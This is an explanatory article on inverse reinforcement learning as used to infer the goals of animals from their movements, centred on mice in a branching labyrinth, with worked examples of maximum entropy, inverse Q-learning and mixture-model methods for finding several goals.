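# Inferring an animal's goals from its behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and what this shows about learning goals from actions

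## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring the goals of a person, robot or animal from a record of its actions. The methods come from machine learning, where an early and well-known use was learning to fly a helicopter from an expert. Since 2022, neuroscientists have applied them to mice exploring a maze, to infer what the animals want at each moment and when their goals change.

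A mouse that has had nothing to drink for nearly a day enters a dark labyrinth, passes six junctions without a wrong turn and reaches a port that dispenses a drop of water. Some time later it runs back to the entrance, which leads to its cage. Anyone who knows about the thirst and the port will say that the mouse wanted water and then wanted to go home. What can an observer conclude from the path alone, a list of places in the order the mouse visited them?

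An animal's actions can narrow down the goals it might have. The labyrinth has 64 dead ends and branches in two at every junction. If the mouse is heading straight for one of those dead ends, its first turn rules out half of them, three turns leave eight candidates, and six turns leave one. Before the first turn, its path gives no information about its destination. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the labyrinth with goals that vary over time. They acknowledge that in their model, too, a single decision may reveal nothing about the current goal.

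The halving argument works only if the mouse is taking the shortest route to somewhere. A mouse that wanders at random also ends up in dead ends, and an observer who took each one for its goal would be wrong every time. Inferring a goal from behaviour always requires some assumption of this kind. Inverse reinforcement learning expresses the assumption mathematically, using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward.

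### The vocabulary, on a mouse

A *state* is the situation the agent is in. In the maze studies, it is the node (a junction or a dead end) where the mouse is. An *action* is what the agent does there, which in the maze means turning left, turning right, reversing or staying. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Because the maze has solid walls, the same action in the same state always leads to the same place, so every transition probability is one or zero. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as the nodes a mouse visited and what it did at each one.

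A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, that represents how much the agent wants it. Reward in this sense is a quantity in a model of the mouse, not the drop of water that the experimenter delivers, so it can be high at a node of the maze where nobody has put anything.

Wanting something six junctions away has to affect the turn the mouse makes now. Two more concepts handle that. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent must wait for it. The *long-run value* of an action, written Q, adds up the reward for taking it and the discounted rewards that can follow. In a maze where each action *a* at node *s* leads to one definite next node *s′*, this gives

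Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q of any action at s′)

Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, the last term becomes an average over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. (Ashwood and colleagues replace the highest Q with a smoothed version, which also gives a node some credit for leaving several good moves open.)

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) sets γ to 0.97 for the labyrinth. Suppose the model uses that value, gives a reward of 1 for entering the water port and 0 for everything else, and ends the run at the port. For a mouse at the central junction, six moves from the port, the correct first turn has a value of 0.97⁵, about 0.859. A wrong turn that the mouse corrects at once adds two moves, so its value is 0.97⁷, about 0.808.

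A *policy* is the probability of each action in each state. An agent that always took the action of highest value would never make a mistake, and a single wrong turn would then be enough to refute any proposed reward function. Real mice make wrong turns. The maze models therefore use a *Boltzmann policy*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) ÷ (the sum of exp Q(s, b) over all actions b)

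With the numbers above, the correct turn is only about 5 per cent more probable than the wrong one, because their values differ by 0.051. If the reward at the port were 100 instead, the difference would be 5.1 and the correct turn would be about 160 times as probable. The size of the numbers in a reward function therefore matters as well as their pattern. As the differences in value grow, the mouse's predicted behaviour changes from wandering to going straight to its target.

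### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts with rewards that someone specifies. An algorithm uses them to compute values, which then determine behaviour. Neuroscientists have built many models of animals this way, but Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that such models need a reward function, which is hard to specify for a complex task. If a mouse chooses between two spouts, the researcher can score water as 1 and no water as 0. It is much less clear what rewards to assign when a mouse that has just had a drink wanders off to the far side of a maze.

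The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain a given set of trajectories. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first formalised this for machine learning. They wanted to use it for apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill by observing an expert, and for finding out what reward a "natural system" optimises. The mouse studies have taken up the second use. According to Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell had suggested models of human and animal behaviour as an application when he introduced the idea, because such models are difficult to specify by hand. Ng and Russell also recognised from the start the central difficulty that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

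Any answer to the inverse problem depends on assumptions the researcher makes about the animal. If the animal chooses roughly in line with long-run value, discounts the future at a given rate and knows where each turn leads, then the inferred rewards make its path probable. Ashwood and colleagues list their reliance on one such assumption, the Boltzmann policy, among the limitations of their study.

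The requirement that the mouse knows the maze seems the most doubtful of these, since every mouse first enters the labyrinth without knowing it. But mice may learn it quickly. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mice in a different, three-dimensional labyrinth. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the animal finds any reward, as it builds a model of its surroundings. Ashwood and colleagues partly avoided the problem by selecting trajectories that resembled one another, which happened to exclude roughly the first 25 from each animal.

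### What "intention" means here

A single fixed reward function is a poor fit for a mouse that runs to the port and later runs home, and several models in this field let the rewards change within a trajectory. Zhu and colleagues use a short list of reward functions, only one of which is active at any time. They call each entry an intention. In the mathematics, an intention is an index, the number 1 or 2, that identifies the active reward function. Despite the name, the model does not require the mouse to be aware of a purpose, to plan, or to represent the goal in any form.

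Other papers use different terms for much the same thing. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the term hidden modes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Ashwood and colleagues use "goal maps", which differ because several can be active at once, each with its own weight.

In psychology, attributing intentions involves more than inferring a goal. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) describes theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states to others, including beliefs and knowledge as well as desires. A person can understand that someone is looking for a toy in the wrong box because they believe it is there. The basic maze models cannot represent false beliefs, so they would treat a mouse that mistook one corridor for another as wanting something else, or treat its behaviour as noise.

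Researchers name intentions after fitting the model, so the names deserve the same caution. Zhu and colleagues fitted two intentions to the thirsty mice. One intention's policy led the mice to the water port, and they named it "thirsty". The other's led the mice towards the maze entrance and kept them there, and they named it "tired". The model included no measurement of tiredness, and a hungry mouse would have made the same run, because the cage beyond the entrance also held the animals' food. Ashwood and colleagues, Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues all call their counterpart "home", which is closer to the evidence.

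### The labyrinth and its data

Most of these studies analyse the same recordings, from an experiment that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Their labyrinth is a flat box about 60 centimetres square, divided into corridors that form a symmetrical branching tree. It has 127 nodes, made up of 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. A tunnel connects the entrance to an ordinary mouse cage. The researchers opened the tunnel in the evening and left each mouse alone to do as it liked for seven hours in the dark, while an infrared camera filmed from below.

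Ten mice had gone without water for up to 24 hours and could drink only from a port at one of the maze's dead ends. After each drop, the port shut off for 90 seconds. Another ten had free access to water in the cage and none in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, and Rosenberg and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Nobody had trained the mice, but a typical one still provided a lot of data, taking about 16,000 steps from node to node in the night.

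All ten thirsty mice found the port within about 33 minutes. After roughly ten drinks they commonly took the shortest route to it from the entrance, and late in the night about three quarters of their runs along this route had no errors. To check whether the mice were following scent or marks on the walls, the researchers rotated the maze, or only its floor, by 180 degrees for four experienced mice. Three went directly to the correct port on their next entry, and the fourth tried the opposite dead end once before finding it. This is reasonable support for treating a mouse's position as its state, at least once it knows the maze.

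The direct runs are the easiest behaviour to interpret, but they are only a small part of what the mice did. Rosenberg and colleagues divided the time in the maze into direct walks to the water, direct walks to the exit, and everything else, which they called exploring. Exploring took up 84 per cent of the thirsty mice's time in the maze and 95 per cent of the others'. Even straight after a drink, the mice went exploring about nine times in ten.

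Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the mice's exploration of the maze follows from local habits at junctions. The mice preferred to go forward rather than back, to alternate left and right turns, and to take a side branch rather than continue straight on. A simulated walker with four such turning probabilities, no map and no destination covered the maze about 87 per cent as efficiently as the real mice, against 60 per cent for a walker that turned at random. Some later models give exploration its own reward function, but an observer who assumed that every turn served a goal would mistake some habits for goals.

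The 90-second rule creates a different problem. A port that has just given water isn't worth visiting again until it has had time to reset, but if the model's state is only the mouse's node, the state is the same before and after the reset. Many of the mice's visits went unrewarded because they came too early.

### Scoring a model's predictions

A mouse can't report its goals, so researchers judge a fitted model by how well it predicts what the mouse did. The usual measure is the *log-likelihood per decision*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible action. The score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the mouse chose, averaged over all steps. A model that gave every chosen action a probability of 1 would score 0. Real scores are negative, and scores closer to 0 are better.

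A model that guesses evenly among four moves gives each a probability of one quarter, which scores −1.39 in natural logarithms. Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and report bits, so the same guess scores −2. Dividing a natural-log score by 0.693 converts it to bits. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A model that gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 1 per cent scores −4.6 for that step, and one that gave it zero scores minus infinity.

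A model should be judged by its score on *held-out* data, trajectories that were not used to fit it, because a flexible enough model can memorise the ones that were. Sheng and colleagues divided 238 trajectories of thirsty mice into five parts and tested on each part in turn. With a single reward function, their model scored −0.87, which is equivalent to giving the correct move a probability of 42 per cent every time. This is better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random, but still far from certain prediction.

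Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The best models of Rosenberg and colleagues, which contain no rewards and predict each turn from the few nodes before it, leave 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision. In natural logarithms this is a score of −0.86, almost the same as that of the single-reward model of Sheng and colleagues. But Rosenberg and colleagues predicted only exploratory moves at T-junctions, where they counted three options, and left out dead ends, where the mouse can only turn back. Guessing among three options scores −1.58 bits, so their models gained about 0.35 bits over chance. The model of Sheng and colleagues gained about 0.74 bits, but on a set of decisions that included the easy ones at dead ends.

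The inverse reinforcement learning papers also use different trajectories. Ashwood and colleagues recorded the mouse's position once a second and used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories, keeping 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. Ke and colleagues, who give the length of those trajectories as only about 20 steps, cut the thirsty mice's raw node sequences into 238 stretches of 500 steps. Sheng and colleagues later used the same division.

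## How is one reward function recovered from observed actions?

The log-likelihood used to score a fitted model can also be used to fit one, by searching for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. Trying every reward function is impossible, even for a maze with 127 nodes, so the models of the labyrinth mice rely on two shortcuts. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts with a guess at the reward function and repeatedly corrects it. Inverse action-value iteration estimates the policy by counting the animal's choices, then calculates rewards that would produce that policy. Zhu and colleagues note that, with only one goal, their own model reduces to inverse action-value iteration, and the model of Ashwood and colleagues reduces to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

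### Guessing a reward and correcting it

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the routes of taxi drivers. They looked for a probability distribution over whole paths in which the average use of each kind of road matched the drivers'. Many distributions meet that condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. Where every action has a definite outcome, as in the labyrinth, the probability of a path under this distribution is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two paths with the same reward are therefore equally probable, and one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

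The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so an algorithm can't list them all. It works backwards instead, using equations that link the value of each state to the values of the states one step later. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them in this form:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

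V(s) = log (the sum of exp Q(s, b) over all actions b)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations and the Boltzmann policy that follows from them. They are "soft" because V, the value of being in a state, is the smoothed maximum of Q that Ashwood and colleagues use. With two actions worth 10 and 0, V is almost exactly 10, but with two actions worth 1 each, V is 1.69. *Soft value iteration* starts with arbitrary values, applies the first two equations to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing.

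The log-likelihood of a trajectory is then the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over its steps, plus a term for the transitions that does not depend on the reward. The slope of the log-likelihood gives the direction in which to change the reward. If the reward function has one number per node, the slope for a node is the number of times the mouse visited it minus the number the current model predicts, with later visits counting for less when there is a discount factor. The algorithm raises the reward of nodes that the mouse visited more often than predicted, lowers the reward of the others, recomputes the policy and compares again.

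To see the loop at a single junction, suppose a mouse turned left in 80 of 100 runs, each run ended with the turn, and the reward for turning right is fixed at 0. The estimated reward for turning left also starts at 0, so the model predicts a left turn half the time. The observed share is 0.8, so the error is 0.3, and with a step size of 1 the estimate rises to 0.3. The model then predicts a left turn 57 per cent of the time, so the error is 0.23 and the estimate rises to 0.53. The corrections shrink as the estimate approaches log 4, about 1.39, where the model predicts exactly 80 per cent.

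This search can't get stuck on a poor answer when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the log-likelihood then has no peaks lower than its highest one. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) showed this for a version of the method that also handles chance. The 2008 formula for paths can go wrong when actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a long, safe route or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The path formula can make a successful trip by the shortcut highly probable simply because its reward is high, as if the agent could choose the outcome. The later version avoids this bias by using *causal* entropy, which measures only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent has seen so far. In the labyrinth, where the outcome of a turn is certain, the two versions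 agree.

There is less agreement about what the randomness in the policy represents. Gleave and Toyer use it to model an imperfect agent's mistakes. Economists independently derived the same choice probabilities in their dynamic discrete choice models. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent in these models always takes its best action, but the observer sees only part of the information behind the choice. A mouse that turns right one time in five may be making errors, or it may be following a smell that the camera cannot record. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so a good fit does not favour either.

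Ziebart and his co-authors tested the 2008 method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described the roads by 22 features, such as speed limits and types of turn, and fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips. They then used it to predict the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and end. The model's most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72 per cent for a prediction of the fastest route. Google Maps has since applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of the technique.

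In the taxi test, the model was given each driver's destination and had to learn only how drivers weigh one road against another. In this respect the test is easier than the mouse problem, where the destination is the main thing a researcher wants to find out.

### Calculating the reward from counts

Maximum entropy methods are slow because every correction to the reward requires a new round of planning. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, avoid this by working in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reward. If the animal follows a Boltzmann policy, the difference in value between two actions is the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

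Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

The probabilities on the right can come from counting. The method then subtracts the discounted value of what can follow the action to find the reward for the action itself.

Take the same junction, but let the run continue after the turn. The mouse went left 80 times and right 20 times. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2 are −0.223 and −1.609, so the left turn is worth 1.386 more than the right. Suppose the best action available after a left turn has a value of 1, the best after a right turn has a value of 0, and γ is 0.9. The future then accounts for 0.9 of the difference. The remaining 0.486 must come from the turn itself, so

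r(left) − r(right) = 1.386 − 0.9 = 0.486

Rewards of 0.243 for left and −0.243 for right satisfy this, as does any other pair with the same difference. The values of the two turns are then 0.243 + 0.9 = 1.143 and −0.243, which differ by 1.386, so the left turn is four times as probable as the right. If the best value after a left turn had been 2 instead, the difference in reward would have been 1.386 − 1.8 = −0.414. The inferred reward would then be lower for turning left than for turning right, even though the mouse turned left four times out of five, because with equal rewards it would have turned left even more often.

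With more than two actions, Kalweit and colleagues write one equation for each:

r(s, a) = η(a) + the average of r(s, b) − η(b) over the other actions b

Here η(a) is log π(a | s) minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A junction with four possible moves gives four linear equations in four unknown rewards. Kalweit and colleagues prove that this system always has a solution, but it leaves one constant free in each state. If every run ends, the algorithm starts at the final states, which have no future value to subtract, and works backwards, solving each state once. A mouse in the labyrinth can always turn round, so the maze has no such order, and the algorithm has to pass over the nodes repeatedly until the rewards converge.

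Kalweit and colleagues compared inverse action-value iteration with maximum entropy on a simulated 32-by-32 grid, using 1.7 million recorded steps. Inverse action-value iteration took under two minutes and recovered the hidden reward almost perfectly. Maximum entropy took eight hours, and its policy scored much worse under the true reward. But the simulated agent followed exactly the kind of policy that inverse action-value iteration assumes, and there was plenty of data.

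Counting works poorly when data are scarce. If the animal happened not to take an action, that action's estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so in practice the software has to set a minimum probability. In the same simulation, a neural-network version of maximum entropy did better than counting with up to 256 short demonstrations, or about two steps per grid square. A typical labyrinth mouse takes more than 120 steps per node in a night, though they are unevenly distributed.

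The methods also differ in how they value the future. Inverse action-value iteration uses the highest Q at the next state (the hard maximum) instead of the smoothed maximum. It therefore assumes that the animal chooses noisily now but values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect. Ziebart and colleagues had criticised this assumption in 2008. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Under the hard maximum, the two possible first moves are equally good, so the separate route gets a probability of one half and the other two get a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route one third. On the taxi data, a hard-maximum model matched 77 per cent of the distance, slightly less than maximum entropy.

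Zhu and colleagues found the reverse in a simulated grid, where inverse action-value iteration predicted behaviour better even with a single goal. They suggest this is because the method solves for the reward exactly instead of approaching it in steps. Neither result shows which assumption suits a mouse. The taxi example matters less in the labyrinth, where only one direct route connects any two places, but extra exits still raise a junction's soft value.

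Inverse action-value iteration requires a model of where each action leads. *Inverse Q-learning*, from the same paper, doesn't, and learns from recorded steps one at a time. It keeps a running count of the actions taken in each state and a running estimate of the discounted value that follows each action, which Kalweit and colleagues call a shifted Q-function. After each step, it moves its estimates of the reward and the values slightly towards what the equations require. On the simulated grid, it took 21 minutes and was less accurate than inverse action-value iteration, but much closer to the truth than maximum entropy. It is more useful in tasks where chance decides what follows an action and the researcher doesn't know the odds than in a maze with known walls, where there is little reason to give up the accuracy of inverse action-value iteration.

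### What single-reward models have found in animals

The most detailed single-reward study of an animal is of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Worms later seek the temperature at which they grew up if they had food there, and avoid a temperature at which they starved. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) wanted to know what information the worms use to do this. They kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, then placed 80 to 150 at a time on an agar plate with a temperature gradient of 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, and tracked them with a camera for an hour.

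Yamaguchi and colleagues did not use a worm's position as its state, since the worm has no way of knowing where it is on the plate. They used the temperature it was experiencing and how fast that temperature was changing. Their model has no separate actions. It assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as it already is, and that departing from this drift has a cost:

probability of next state s′ ∝ (probability of drifting to s′) × exp v(s′)

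Here *v* is the long-run value of a state, minus a penalty for steering. The researchers chose the values that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty for large differences in value between neighbouring states. They then calculated the rewards from these values.

For fed worms, value was highest when the temperature was 20°C and steady. The model gave higher value to warming below 20°C and to cooling above it, so the worms were using the rate of temperature change to steer. Value was also higher for moving along a line of constant temperature, whatever that temperature was. Starved worms still followed these lines but no longer headed for 20°C. Value was lower there than at the surrounding temperatures, and the worms didn't seem to use the rate of change to move away from it.

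Several checks support the result for fed worms. A model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one that used temperature alone. Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C, as the real ones had. Yamaguchi and colleagues also scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times, keeping their overall smoothness, and found that both patterns were stronger in the real data than chance would explain. That test rules out aimless wandering, but not a different purposeful strategy. The most persuasive evidence comes from worms without AFD, a pair of sensory neurons that earlier work had shown to respond to temperature changes. These worms did not steer by rate of change, and their inferred values were simply higher at colder temperatures. However, the model captured only the worms' gradual turns, not their sharp ones.

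Ke and colleagues review three other studies of this kind. In 2014, Sezener and colleagues mapped the rewards of rats roaming a square enclosure and found that these rewards changed after training. In 2018, Hirakawa and colleagues inferred which features of the environment shearwaters prefer, and found that males and females favour different migration routes. The same year, Pinsler and colleagues inferred rewards that reproduced the flocking of pigeons and identified which birds led and which followed. All these studies, like the one on worms, assume that a single reward function governs an animal's behaviour throughout a recording.

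### To the water, then home

Yamaguchi and colleagues could fit separate reward functions to fed and starved worms because they had decided which worms to feed. A thirsty mouse in the labyrinth becomes less thirsty when it drinks during the recording, and the data don't label when its goal changes.

A mouse that never made a mistake would run from the entrance through six junctions to the water port, drink, and run straight home, over and over. At each junction it would go deeper into the maze on the way in and back towards the entrance on the way out. A model with one fixed reward function has only one set of probabilities for each junction, so the best it can do is give each of these two directions a probability of one half. Its log-likelihood is then −0.69 per decision, even though every move is predictable. It also gives a faultless run through the six junctions a probability of 1 in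 64, although experienced mice usually managed one.

Putting a reward at the port and another at the entrance does not solve the problem. At any junction between them, if going deeper has a higher long-run value than going back, a mouse that has just drunk should turn round and return to the port. If going deeper has a lower value, a thirsty mouse should turn round before it reaches the water. If the two values are equal, the model predicts that the mouse will choose either direction with equal probability. Rewarding actions instead of places fails in the same way, because the mouse still has only one policy at each junction.

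A record of the mouse's thirst would avoid this difficulty, because the model could then treat "at this junction, thirsty" and "at this junction, not thirsty" as different states with different values. But the recordings contain only the mouse's movements. The difficulty also arises outside mazes. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) modelled mice hunting crickets and inferred that they switch between a small number of objectives during a single hunt.

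## How can several goals be found when nobody has labelled them?

In the simplest case, each trajectory has a single intention from start to finish. Suppose a researcher cuts a mouse's night into separate runs, and in each run the mouse is either going for water or going home. If every run were labelled, the researcher could sort the runs into two groups and fit a reward function to each. Without labels, the researcher needs the reward functions to sort the runs and the sorted runs to estimate the reward functions. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) solved the two problems together in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, and the models that let a mouse change its goal during a run build on the same idea.

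### The mixture likelihood

Their method fits a *mixture model*, in which each piece of data comes from one of several hidden sources. Here the pieces of data are trajectories and the sources are K intentions. Each intention k has its own reward function, which determines a policy πₖ, and a *mixing weight* ρₖ, the share of all trajectories that follow it. The probability of the actions in a trajectory is then

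P(actions) = the sum over all k of ρₖ × πₖ(a₁ | s₁) × πₖ(a₂ | s₂) × … × πₖ(aₙ | sₙ)

The model multiplies the probabilities of all the actions under each intention, then adds the results across intentions. If it instead averaged the policies at every step, it would be equivalent to a single policy and could not use a mouse's earlier choices to predict its later ones.

Suppose a mouse comes to the same junction four times in one trajectory and turns each time either towards the water or towards home. It chooses water with probability 0.9 under intention 1 and 0.1 under intention 2, and both intentions are equally common. The mouse goes to water, water, water, home. The probability of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729 under intention 1 and 0.0009 under intention 2. The *responsibility* of intention 1, the probability that it produced the trajectory, is therefore 0.0729 ÷ 0.0738,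 or about 0.99. The one turn towards home makes little difference because each turn to water multiplies the odds in favour of intention 1 by nine and each turn towards home divides them by nine, which leaves odds of 81 to 1.

The mixture's predictions improve as the trajectory goes on. Before the first turn, it gives water a probability of 0.5. After one turn to water, the responsibility of intention 1 is 0.9, and the probability of a second turn to water is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Averaged over all the four-choice trajectories that the two intentions would produce, the mixture scores about −0.485 per decision. The best single policy, which chooses water half the time, scores −0.693. An observer who knew the intention in advance would score −0.325, and the mixture approaches that score as trajectories get longer.

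### Expectation-maximisation

The example takes the two policies as known. To estimate them from unlabelled trajectories, Babeş-Vroman and her co-authors used *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data, in this case the missing labels:

1. Choose K, and give each intention a random reward function and mixing weight.
2. Compute the responsibility of each intention for each trajectory.
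3. Refit each intention's reward function to all the trajectories by inverse reinforcement learning, counting each trajectory in proportion to the intention's responsibility for it.
4. Set each mixing weight to the intention's average responsibility, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that at the junction we have a large set of four-choice trajectories, in the proportions that the true policies would produce, and we start from poor guesses of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two intentions' probabilities of choosing water. In the first round, intention 1's responsibility is only 0.84 even for a trajectory with four turns to water. With one junction, refitting the reward function only requires matching the weighted share of turns to water. This share is 0.75 for intention 1, so the guesses move to 0.75 and 0.25. They reach 0.88 and 0.12 in the second round, and 0.90 and 0.10 in the third. The small difference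 between the first guesses is enough to begin sorting the trajectories, and each improvement in the sorting improves the policies.

Step 3 is the single-goal problem with weights, so almost any single-goal method can solve it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven, including maximum entropy. Their own method follows the slope of the log-likelihood under a Boltzmann policy.

The researchers first tested the clustering on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert walked to the goal and always avoided the puddles, and another ignored them. The first provided five trajectories and the second seven. The researchers deliberately set K, the number of clusters, higher than needed, at 5. After ten rounds, EM had produced two distinct policies and three copies of them, and the researchers worked out by hand which cluster belonged to which expert. EM put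 the clear trajectories in the right clusters and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters, as it should, since an expert who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by luck. After the first round, the model gave one trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the one who avoided them.

The second test used a simulated highway. One person drove in four styles, either hitting or avoiding other cars and either avoiding the verge or not minding it. The program was then given a new stretch of driving in one style and had to infer what the driver wanted and drive accordingly. It computed the probability that the new stretch belonged to each cluster and averaged the clusters' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. It did better than both a learner that used only the new stretch and one that pooled all the driving as if it had a single goal. The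 result supports separating the goals before learning from them. But a person who acts out four styles on request probably produces more distinct clusters than four ordinary drivers would, and the researchers had told the program which features could matter, such as collisions and leaving the road.

### The need for repeated choices

If each trajectory contains only one choice at the junction, a mixture in which half the mice want water and half want to go home predicts water with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A single policy in which no mouse cares and each chooses at random predicts the same. Both models have a log-likelihood of −0.693 per choice, and more trajectories of this kind would not separate them. Telling them apart requires repeated choices made under the same intention.

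Two choices per trajectory are enough to rule out the single policy, because the mixture gives two turns to water a probability of 0.41, while the random policy gives 0.25. But they are not enough to identify the intentions. Suppose 60 per cent of trajectories come from an intention that leads to water with probability 0.83, and the rest from one that leads there with probability 0.01. Every pair of choices is then as probable as before, to within rounding. More pairs would not help, as *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains for mixtures of this type, because the data can only show how often a pair contains zero, one or two turns to water. The third of these frequencies follows from the other two, so they cannot determine three unknowns, the two policies and the mixing weight. A third choice would distinguish the two mixtures, because the first gives three turns to water a probability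 of 0.365 and the second gives 0.339.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved the general rule in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*. If all the observations in each group come independently from the same hidden source, then 2m − 1 observations per group are enough to identify any mixture of m sources. With 2m − 2, some mixtures fit the data no better than another mixture with no more sources. Two intentions therefore need three choices per group, and five need nine. The theorem assumes nothing about the sources. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits the earlier result for choices between two options to the statistician Henry Teicher in 1963.

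A mouse in a maze rarely makes the same choice three times in a row, but a reward function connects its choices at different junctions, because a mouse that wants water should turn towards it from any junction. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who modelled the labyrinth mice, proved a version of the result for this setting in *TRAIL-IRL*. They assume that the maze and the discount factor are known, that the animal can get from any state to any other, and that each reward function has a standard scale and zero point. If the animal's choices are equally random under every intention, trajectories of 2 × K × (the number of states) − 1 actions are long enough to identify all K intentions. For two intentions and the 127 nodes of the labyrinth, this is 507 actions.

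The 500-step stretches that Ke and colleagues cut from the mouse recordings are almost that long, but the trajectories that Ashwood and colleagues selected are far shorter, at about 20 steps. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so 20 steps may still be enough. In simulations by Zhu, Fang and Zheng with only ten actions per trajectory, adding more trajectories improved the estimates of the reward functions, but the model remained poor at working out which intention a given trajectory had followed.

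Longer trajectories help only while the animal keeps the same intention, and a thirsty mouse may go to the port and leave it several times in 500 steps. The theorems also assume that the researcher knows which choices belong to the same trajectory. A driver's trip or a bird's migration has a natural beginning and end, but seven hours of free movement has no such boundaries within it, so the researcher has to decide where to divide it. A badly placed division can mix two goals in one trajectory before the fitting starts.

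### Letting the data set the number of intentions

EM needs a value for K, the number of goals, which is usually unknown. One solution is to fit the model with several values and compare the predictions. Another is to use a *Bayesian non-parametric* model, which puts no fixed limit on K and infers it along with the other unknowns.

These models assign trajectories to intentions by a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. A trajectory joins an existing intention with a probability proportional to the number of trajectories already assigned to it, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a *concentration parameter*, α. Suppose that six trajectories have intention 1, four have intention 2, and α is 1. Before the model considers the next trajectory's actions, that trajectory has a probability of 6/11 of joining intention 1, 4/11 of joining intention 2 and 1/11 of starting a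 third. These probabilities serve as the mixing weights. The model multiplies each by the probability of the trajectory's actions under that intention, so a new intention lasts only if it explains some trajectories much better than the existing ones do.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) applied the rule to whole trajectories. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a new label for one trajectory, or a small change to one reward function, and accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with better explanations more likely to be accepted. They tested it on recordings of the video game *Mario Bros*, three from each of four players with different habits, such as collecting coins or killing enemies. The algorithm found five clusters and separated the players correctly except for two games. It grouped one of the coin collector's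 games with those of an all-round expert and put one of the enemy killer's games in a cluster of its own. EM mixed up three of the four players when K was 4, and all four when K was 8.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) assigns a goal to each action instead of each trajectory. Identifying a goal still takes repeated choices, so the method allows only very simple goals that many actions can share. Each is a *subgoal*, a reward at one place the agent visited and nothing anywhere else, and actions all over the map can be evidence for the same one. On a grid of 400 squares, the method recovered the four stops of an agent that walked in a loop. Three methods that assume a single reward function failed on this task, for much the same reason that one reward function cannot describe a mouse that goes to the port and then home.

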